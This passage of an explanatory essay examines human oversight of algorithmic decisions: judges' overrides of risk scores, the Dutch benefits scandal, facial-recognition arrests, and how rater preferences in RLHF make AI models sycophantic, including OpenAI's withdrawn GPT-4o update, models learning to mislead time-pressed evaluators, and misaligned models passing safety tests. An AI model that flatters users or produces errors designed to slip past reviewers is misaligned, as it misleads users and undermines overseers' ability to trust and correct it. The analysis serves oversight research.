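Self-protection is a better explanation for how judges responded to Virginia's separate score for sex offenders. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence and a low score changed nothing, yet sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average. Several judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A low score may have given judges an official assessment to cite if someone they sentenced leniently reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a man whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They offer it as a possibility, and they had relatively few sex offence cases to study.

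In Virginia, the scores did not measurably change racial disparities across the state. But disparities grew in the courts where the scores influenced judges most, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Judges could have done this without wanting to favor white defendants, either because of a stereotype or because of case details that the score left out.

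### Are judges' overrides any good?

If judges override the algorithm because they know more than it does, their overrides should improve on its recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended release for about 84 percent of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges overrode 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations.

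A judge can disagree with an algorithm because she wants to release more people or because she thinks it has picked the wrong ones. The researchers separated these two reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18 percent of those released miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 16 percent of those 80 would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge has chosen worse than the algorithm. A judge who only wants to release more people, and releases them in order of their scores, will match the algorithm.

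Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved.

By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Among the judges who did worse, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges could have done better by choosing whom to release at random.

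Those better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the original. The better judges were more accurate than their imitation, so the extra information was helping them. The others were less accurate than theirs, so they would have done better by applying their usual approach to those facts consistently and ignoring everything else. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money.

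Policy preference explains less here than in Virginia. The results were similar within groups defined by age, race and the seriousness of the charge, so a general wish to spare young defendants cannot explain them. Extra insight from meeting the defendant cannot explain them either, because judges in this court usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. Deciding so quickly could be one reason for poor judgement, although the better judges worked in the same court.

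The 90 percent figure is mainly evidence of poor prediction and does not prove that the judges' overrides were biased. Self-interest should push a judge's overrides in one direction, but these went both ways. Based on the published rates, the judges detained roughly 3,800 people whom the algorithm would have released, and released roughly 3,300 whom it would have detained. A judge who mainly feared blame would have little reason to release people the algorithm would have detained.

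The method also cannot detect fear of blame if that fear makes a judge harsher overall. A judge might jail an extra ten people in every hundred to protect her career, and pick the ten with the highest scores. She would then do exactly as well as the algorithm at her release rate, so the analysis would show no problem.

Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The people these judges still released did not behave any better, which suggests that the extra detentions were not well targeted. The judges may have feared being the next one in the news, or a vivid memory may have made violence seem more common than it was. Angelova and colleagues favour the second explanation but describe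 their evidence on causes as suggestive. Either way, the reaction might help explain why recommendations lose influence over time, since every violent rearrest reminds judges of the risks of leniency, while they soon forget defendants who stay out of trouble and come to court.

### Outputs that nobody questioned

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials overrode the algorithm too little. The tax authority's model scored benefit applications, taking nationality into account, and officials then examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, these officials received no explanation of why the model had chosen a case. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded sums that many could not repay.

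Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence. It could be, but the public findings do not establish this. We would need to know whether officials accepted the model's flags more readily for foreign parents than for Dutch parents with the same score. Discrimination in the model would have produced unequal results even if officials had treated all the selected cases alike.

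There is better evidence that the prejudice did not begin with the software. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had also used nationality unlawfully in its own searches for organised fraud. Officials who already suspected foreign applicants would have found the model's selections unsurprising. They also had institutional reasons to accept them. Politicians wanted a crackdown on benefit fraud, and Amnesty argued that the pressure to recover enough money to pay for it gave the tax authority an incentive to find fraud. A reviewer who could not see why the model had picked a case was also poorly placed to object, even if she wanted to.

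Facial recognition has led police to make similar mistakes. In January 2020, officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that the document containing the match carried a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person, and she picked out Williams. Nobody checked his alibi before the arrest.

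The contractor's choice added very little evidence for the match, though it seemed to confirm it. The software searches for people who look like the person in the picture, so an innocent man it selects will probably resemble the thief. Anyone who then compares his photograph with the same video is likely to notice the resemblance. The detectives may have mistaken the contractor's choice for independent evidence.

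The Washington Post's 2025 investigation *Arrested by AI* found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. Police could have cleared most of these people with basic steps such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. A detective who disproves a match loses a solved case, so it would be natural for her to stop looking once she has a name. But a heavy caseload or an exaggerated idea of the software's accuracy would also lead her to skip those steps.

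Wrongful arrests are a poor sample for deciding between these explanations. When a detective checks a match, finds an alibi and drops the suspect, there is no arrest to report, so reporters usually find only the matches that police accepted. They cannot compare how carefully police checked welcome and unwelcome matches. Suppose detectives check 90 percent of all matches properly, with no bias. The other 10 percent would still produce some wrongful arrests, and all of those would involve a failure to check properly.

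In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked volunteers, who had nothing to gain from a match, to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs came with a label giving an earlier decision, supposedly made by a computer or another person. Volunteers were more inclined to see a match when the label said there was one, and the supposed source made no difference. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before they called a pair a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from different ones. A detective who hopes to close a case may lower her standard further, but the study can't show by how much because its volunteers had no such motive.

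### Managers who overrule a test or a forecast

Hiring managers have a more personal interest in the outcome, because they will have to work with the people they choose. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, which found that managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, attributes these overrides to personal bias rather than useful private information. The poor results are evidence against useful private information, at least for the average override. But they are equally consistent with managers favouring candidates they like and with managers sincerely overrating their ability to judge people in an interview.

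Almog's own experiment suggests that people may also override an AI to avoid looking dependent on it. 220 online workers sorted blurred photographs into categories such as "bear" and "truck". After each answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and could switch to it. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus for accuracy. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to compare their rate of switching with the average.

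These participants switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, a fall of about 10 percent, and their accuracy dropped by 2.7 percentage points. They had no financial reason to care what a stranger on a video call thought of them. A manager whose colleagues can see how often she agrees with the software has more at stake. Concern about how she looks to them would make her reject good recommendations whether or not she liked what they recommended. In company records, this would be hard to distinguish from overconfidence.

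Sales forecasts provide the clearest case of overrides that favour good news. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes et al., 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At each company, software produced a statistical forecast of demand for a product, which planners could then adjust. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies, so planners often had information that the software lacked, such as the date of a promotion. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it.

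Planners' upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than their downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction, raising a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a bias towards optimism. The manager in the first section similarly followed advice more readily when it raised her estimate. The software was much simpler than current AI, but the planners were professionals doing their normal jobs, and both the original and adjusted forecasts could be checked against later sales.

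Optimism is a plausible explanation, since high forecasts please sales teams and make targets look achievable. However, planners may also have been less accurate about increases because they had less reliable information about them. A planner who lowers a forecast may know that a customer has cancelled an order, whereas one who raises it may be guessing how well an advertisement will work.

A planner might also raise a forecast on purpose because she is more worried about running out of stock than about having too much. Suppose an unsold item costs the company £1 and a missed sale costs it £4. The company does best if it holds enough stock to meet demand 80 percent of the time:

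share of the time that stock should meet demand = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

That is more stock than the company will usually need. If the planner enters this figure as her forecast, she will seem too optimistic in most months, even though her stock decision is sensible. A company could test for this by asking planners for two numbers, the sales they expect and the stock they want to hold. If they were only guarding against shortages, their sales forecasts should no longer be too high on average. If the forecasts were still too high, wishful thinking would be a more likely explanation, though poor information about promotions could also be the cause.

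## Do the wishes of human raters shape the AI systems they train?

The people who rate answers for an AI company can influence every answer its system later gives, whereas a sales planner who raises a forecast changes one number. If raters favour answers they would like to hear, the system will produce more errors that operators want to believe and are therefore less likely to check.

### How a rater's choice reaches the finished system

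AI companies widely use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The company then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, it trains the AI system to write answers that score highly, while limiting how much this training changes the system's answers.

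Suppose a café owner asks whether she can afford to open a second branch, and the true answer is no. One hundred raters compare that answer with a false but encouraging one, and the true answer loses 60 of the 100 comparisons. Reward models usually treat the gap between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one answer over the other:

score of the welcome answer − score of the true answer = ln(60 / 40) ≈ 0.41

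Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training turns such a gap into behaviour. When there are only two possible answers, their formula becomes:

odds of the welcome answer after training = odds before training × (60 / 40)^k

Here k stands for how hard the company trains the system to get high scores. If the system gave the encouraging answer 20 percent of the time before this training, it will give it 27 percent of the time when k is 1, 65 percent when k is 5 and 94 percent when k is 10. Although 40 of the 100 raters chose the true answer, a strongly trained system almost stops giving it. The result also depends on how often the system gave the encouraging answer at first. If it did so 1 percent of the time, it would do so only 7 percent of the time when k is 5.

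Real systems choose among many possible answers, and the preference of a bare majority of raters does not determine whether training favors welcome answers or truthful ones. Suppose welcome but false answers beat truthful ones 55 to 45 in nine out of ten pairings, but lose 95 to 5 in the tenth because the false claim is absurd. The average log odds of raters preferring the welcome answer are then slightly negative, so mild training would make the system more truthful.

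Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from more candidates, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others. The average scores therefore predicted whether selection would increase or decrease agreement, but they cannot explain why the original raters made their choices.

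### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

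The effects on a trained system were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training began, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause.

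Matching the user's views is no fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by judging whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. They studied three collections of comparisons, including the one from Anthropic:

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
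|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid workers, judging as if they had asked the question | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

With ties left out, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of comparisons in the first two collections and 52 percent in the third. The first figure is close to the one in the café example, but much of this agreement was deserved, and the preference for it was often strongest when the user's claim was valid.

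The collections differed most when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, while raters in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

Chatbot Arena's voters were real users, who may have hoped for a particular answer more than paid workers did. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that systems become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions. However, their explanation does not require raters to want a particular answer. Someone who holds a false belief will think an answer repeating it is accurate, just as the document examiner had reason to trust a tool that agreed with her. Comparing the three collections cannot test the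 conjecture, because their questions and instructions also differ. A company could test it by randomly assigning each pair of answers to the person who asked the question or to a stranger.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

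A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, so it can reflect a wish more directly than a paid rater's choice. But the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's account does not compare the updated model with one trained without the thumbs-up feedback. The episode makes it plausible that users' wishes can shape a system, but it does not show how much they shaped this one.

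A few expert testers warned OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the company's standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Hoping to launch may have made it easier to discount the testers' unease, but a team without that hope might also have trusted test results over an impression, so the decision is not clear evidence of motivated reasoning.

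### Newer models

Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement. The models' rates of undeserved agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent when the user seemed open to it. An operator who shows that she doesn't want objections may therefore receive fewer of the ones she needs.

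Models also agree more when given information about the user. Adding a short user profile before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. These users were invented, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Profiles drawn from users' histories produced the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including a 45 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

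Some of this agreement cannot reflect a stable opinion in the model. *When the market asks no price* reports that, on a benchmark called ELEPHANT, models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48 percent of cases, depending on who was asking. Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study in which the tendency to agree with users was one of three known weaknesses of language models that grew worse, while nearly half disappeared within about 16 months on average.

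### How flattery affects people, and how they rate it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to affirm their actions or to disapprove of them. Afterwards, those who received affirmation rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

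Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral answers as approval. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people more certain and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves.

Participants rated the affirming chatbot's answers about half a point higher in quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a system on ratings like these would reward flattery.

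It is less clear that a wish caused the higher ratings. In two other experiments, 1,605 people only imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. They rated affirming replies 0.64 and 0.90 points higher than disapproving ones, while the gap among people discussing a real conflict was 0.46. If people's own stake in the answer explained the ratings, the gap should probably have been larger for real conflicts. The comparison is rough, because reading a single reply differs in many ways from having a long conversation.

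One of these experiments also included participants who were told that a person had written the reply. They rated it more highly than those who thought an AI had written it, but it did not influence their judgement of the conflict any more strongly. Knowing that the reply came from an AI did not protect people from its influence, as in the experiment where an AI's advice seemed to give people permission to lie about a die roll.

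In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found effects on political opinions as well (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). But people can become more certain without a wish causing it. Like the people whose diagnosis an AI confirmed, someone who thinks a chatbot is usually right has good reason to become surer when it agrees with her. If the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and her mistake is to overrate the chatbot. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even an idealised reasoner can become nearly certain of a false belief after a sycophantic AI repeatedly agrees with it.

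### Ignorance and haste can produce the same errors

A rater may choose a false answer because she cannot tell that it is false. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, paid workers who could not look anything up chose between a persuasive argument for it and an explanation of why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were judging answers to someone else's question and had little reason to hope that the misconception was true, so ignorance explains their mistakes better than wishful thinking does.

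Haste can have a similar effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers to reading questions within three minutes and its computer programs within ten. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and had no reason to want a particular answer. After training with a reward meant to imitate human approval, the model was hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for one set of reading questions and 18 points for programs. The model had apparently become better at producing errors that people with little time would miss.

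A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the size of this effect. They found that the training software had cut the reading passages so short that, for more than 85 percent of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model had not seen the passages at all. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but not correct ones. When the researchers supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

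Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. It sometimes is, but an experiment that withholds the evidence evaluators need to judge correctly is a poor guide to how often ordinary training makes a system misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can give a system an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

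Raters' emotions could also affect their ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions change which answers raters prefer. For example, if calm raters chose a comforting but false answer half the time, distressed raters chose it 70 percent of the time, and half the raters were distressed, the false answer would win 60 of every 100 comparisons. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not help, because the average itself would have shifted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no data.

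### Do the remedies work?

The right remedy depends on why raters make mistakes. More time and access to reference material should help raters who are rushed or uninformed, but may do little for those who want a particular answer to be true. When raters share that wish, asking several of them to rate each pair of answers can increase its effect on the result. If each of five raters independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the welcome answer, the majority will choose it 68 percent of the time. The true answer would gain the same advantage from a majority vote if each rater had a 60 percent chance of choosing it instead.

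Better instructions and a different choice of raters might reduce flattery. Community Alignment's raters often marked down answers that agreed with invalid claims, so human feedback need not favour flattery. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any systems on the three collections, and they could not tell whether the raters, the questions or the instructions caused the difference. Their results are a reason to try training raters to resist undeserved agreement, but do not show that such training works.

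Companies can also replace human raters with AI models or automatic checks. A program can test whether computer code runs correctly without being influenced by anyone's wishes. Few such checks exist for advice about a quarrel or a business plan, so companies often use another AI model to judge these answers. That model's instructions can also lead it to favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". Training a small model with rules that emphasised these qualities led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for rules that emphasised their opposites. The researchers had picked qualities likely to cause problems, and 20 chosen at random had mixed effects. Still, the experiment shows that a system can learn to flatter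 without human raters wanting it to.

An AI judge can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model scored. The answers it then scored highest were less sycophantic than those it scored highest without the request, but still much more sycophantic than those chosen by an ideal judge that always picked truthful answers.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the café example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference, and the system would give the encouraging answer 20 percent of the time, as it did before training. The correction stops training from making sycophancy worse but does not remove what was already there. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, including implied agreement. They cite earlier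 work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but they have not tested their own version.

Written rules alone do not prevent sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines already had a section against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. It made these promises in the week after it withdrew the update, so its account cannot show whether the changes worked.

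Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured near-zero rates of undeserved agreement for some Claude models, which suggests that companies can make it rare, at least on one test. The results do not show which training methods were responsible. A test before release could also miss much of the problem if it left out the information a system has about its users. Adding a user profile raised such agreement by only 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, but by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

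## How much does this weaken human oversight of AI?

A company can test its AI system for sycophancy before release, but some errors will still reach users. Many laws and company policies rely on a human reviewer to catch them. In the United States, keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). A reviewer can catch errors only if she can see the evidence, is able to judge it, has the authority to act and is willing to find fault. If she wants the AI's output to be true, the main risk is that she will be less willing to find fault with it.

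### What does a reviewer need?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four similar conditions. The reviewer must have the power to change what the system does, or at least its effects. She must know enough about the risk and how to reduce it. She must have enough self-control to choose an action and carry it through. She may lack this if she is exhausted or the job is so dull that her mind wanders. She must also have "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, but is an effective overseer only if she also has fitting intentions.

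One example is a personnel manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. If she can correct an unfair shortlist only by interviewing people who look weaker on paper, her duty to hire the best gives her a reason to neglect the check.

A reviewer can sincerely want to find every mistake and still check outputs she welcomes less carefully. Her employer can also affect how willing she is to look for mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count willingness as part of a reviewer's capability and warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

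A reviewer's wishes can weaken oversight most when it would otherwise work well. If she can recognise only one error in ten even when she looks hard, her wishes can make her miss only that one. The Dutch officials who were not told why a model had flagged a family would have struggled to catch its mistakes whatever they wanted.

### A simple model of selective review

The experiments so far do not give a typical reviewer's catch rates, so the numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of unwelcome errors and 30 percent of welcome ones. If w is the share of errors that are welcome, then:

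share of errors caught = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 0.8 − 0.5w

| Share of errors that are welcome | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of missed errors that are welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 78% |
| 90% | 35% | 65% | 97% |

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row. An auditor who tested her with equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome errors would find that she catches 55 percent of them. If she worked with a sycophantic system whose errors were mostly welcome, she might catch only 35 percent. Nearly all the errors she missed would favour the result she wanted, so they would add up instead of cancelling out.

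The 50-point gap is probably larger than wishful thinking alone would usually produce. In Thaler's experiment on political news, which held prior beliefs constant, people rated welcome messages as 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than unwelcome ones. If the reviewer's catch rates differed by the same amount, she might catch 80 percent of unwelcome errors and 71 percent of welcome ones. Overall, she would then catch about 76 percent of errors with an even mix and 72 percent when nine in ten were welcome. This comparison is rough because Thaler measured trust in messages rather than the share of errors caught, and the participants did not have a job or a product launch at stake.

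Prior beliefs can also weaken oversight. A missed error has the same effect whether the reviewer hoped the output was right or merely expected it to be.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers want the same result. Suppose each of them misses 70 percent of welcome errors. If their misses are independent, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of welcome errors get past both. If they share the same wish and miss exactly the same errors, 70 percent get past both, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Most pairs would fall somewhere in between, since two people who want the same answer may still notice different things. If r is the correlation between their misses, then:

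share of welcome errors that get past both = 0.49 + 0.21r

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is about 60 percent.

Having a colleague may also make each reviewer less careful. When Gaube and colleagues mapped out the oversight of a hiring system, they noted a risk that having two designated overseers would diffuse responsibility. If each overseer missed 80 percent of the errors whose conclusions they liked, 64 percent would get past both even if their misses were independent.

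### Officials who review algorithmic decisions

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that many people see human officials as an essential check on biased algorithms. Officials often review only the cases that an algorithm has flagged, so all the outputs they see support the same conclusion. At the rates in the model, a reviewer who wants to find fraud would catch 30 percent of the false flags, because each is a welcome error, while one who would rather not accuse anyone would find them unwelcome and catch 80 percent.

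Officials have been studied more than AI users or company staff, and the results do not show a consistent bias towards harshness. Dutch civil servants were more lenient towards minority teachers, Virginia judges were lenient towards many young offenders, and the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' research made poor overrides towards both harshness and leniency.

These results suggest that poor judgement may weaken official oversight as much as wishes do. Lack of time is another problem. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item, Hindi (2025) quotes the researcher Ben Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

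### Users who approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as changing a company's software, and may ask its user to approve the risky ones. The user wants the task done, and approving a request usually brings that closer. Most of the agent's harmful requests will therefore be welcome errors, unless the harm is obvious to the user. The risk also grows with the length of the task. If an agent makes three harmful requests and the user has a 30 percent chance of catching each one, then:

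probability that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

Even a user with an 80 percent chance of catching each request would let at least one through about half the time.

This argument comes from the model, and there is little direct evidence about how users' wishes affect their approvals. The closest experiments in earlier sections concern what people ask machines to do. In Köbis and colleagues' research, most people who could set a vague goal for a machine let it cheat on their behalf. Someone who has already asked for profit above accuracy seems unlikely to object when the agent asks permission to take a profitable but dishonest step.

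Human approval offers even less protection when the harm falls on someone other than the approver. In the Krafton case, the person who could have rejected ChatGPT's plan wanted it to work.

Boredom could also lead users to approve harmful requests. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact. Researchers could separate the effect of boredom from that of wanting to finish a task by planting the same harmful command in some requests that would finish the task and in others that would delay it. If users approved the command more often in requests that would finish the task, boredom alone could not explain the difference.

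### Company staff who judge safety evidence

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff review test results and other evidence about whether it is safe. Some of them may want to release it because they own shares in the company or have spent months building the model. If they check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, they are more likely to miss an error that clears a dangerous model than one that condemns a safe model. The first error can harm the public, while the second mainly delays the release and loses the company money. A misaligned model that behaved well only during tests would cause the first kind of error.

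Selective checking could happen without anyone hiding a result. Suppose a test correctly fails a dangerous model 90 percent of the time. Staff accept a pass at once, but after a fail they look for a fault in the test and run it again, up to three times in all. If the runs are independent, then:

probability that the dangerous model passes = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

With a single run it would be 10 percent. Each rerun might look reasonable by itself, because tests often do have faults.

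Direct evidence on whether staff behave this way is scarce. OpenAI's release of its sycophantic update to GPT-4o is not conclusive evidence, and the closest measurements come from other settings, such as sales planners' forecasts and Little and Nunnari's experiment on people who had to argue for a side. Sterz and colleagues write that their conditions can apply to many roles in AI development, but their paper is conceptual and contains no data on release decisions.

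Staff can also have reasons to hope for alarming results. A harmful release may bring lawsuits, and a safety researcher may build her reputation by finding dangers. People with opposing wishes are less likely to miss the same errors, so the conflict of interest is most serious when everyone with the authority to stop a release would gain from it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the companies that provide these systems must enable overseers to:

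- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The two people don't need to have different interests, so two detectives who both wanted to close a case could satisfy the requirement.

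Article 14 of the AI Act contains nothing about what overseers want. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Sterz and colleagues likewise find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do, not why they do it. They add that the Act's large fines still give companies a strong incentive to comply.

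A warning about automation bias may not help a selective reviewer, who checks unwelcome outputs more closely than welcome ones. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form of automation bias with negligence and the strong form with excessive deference to the machine. Someone who defers to the machine would also have accepted the opposite output, but a selective reviewer would have searched it for faults. If a trainer tells her that people rely too much on AI, she may become stricter with unwelcome outputs and no stricter with welcome ones. Researchers could test this by giving the warning to half of a group of reviewers.

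Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The Act explicitly requires only the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the organisation that uses the system controls their workload and training. It usually also sets their bonuses and targets, so it has more influence than the provider over what they hope to find. Article 26(2) requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention conflicts of interest.

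Enforcement would be difficult even for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision can rarely prove a bias, and that people may disagree about which decision was correct. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine records such as the times of overseers' decisions. To prove selective review, an expert would also need to know which outputs the overseer welcomed.

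These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14 covers only oversight of systems in use, so it does not govern how a company's staff judge safety evidence before a release.

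### Can weak oversight be worse than none?

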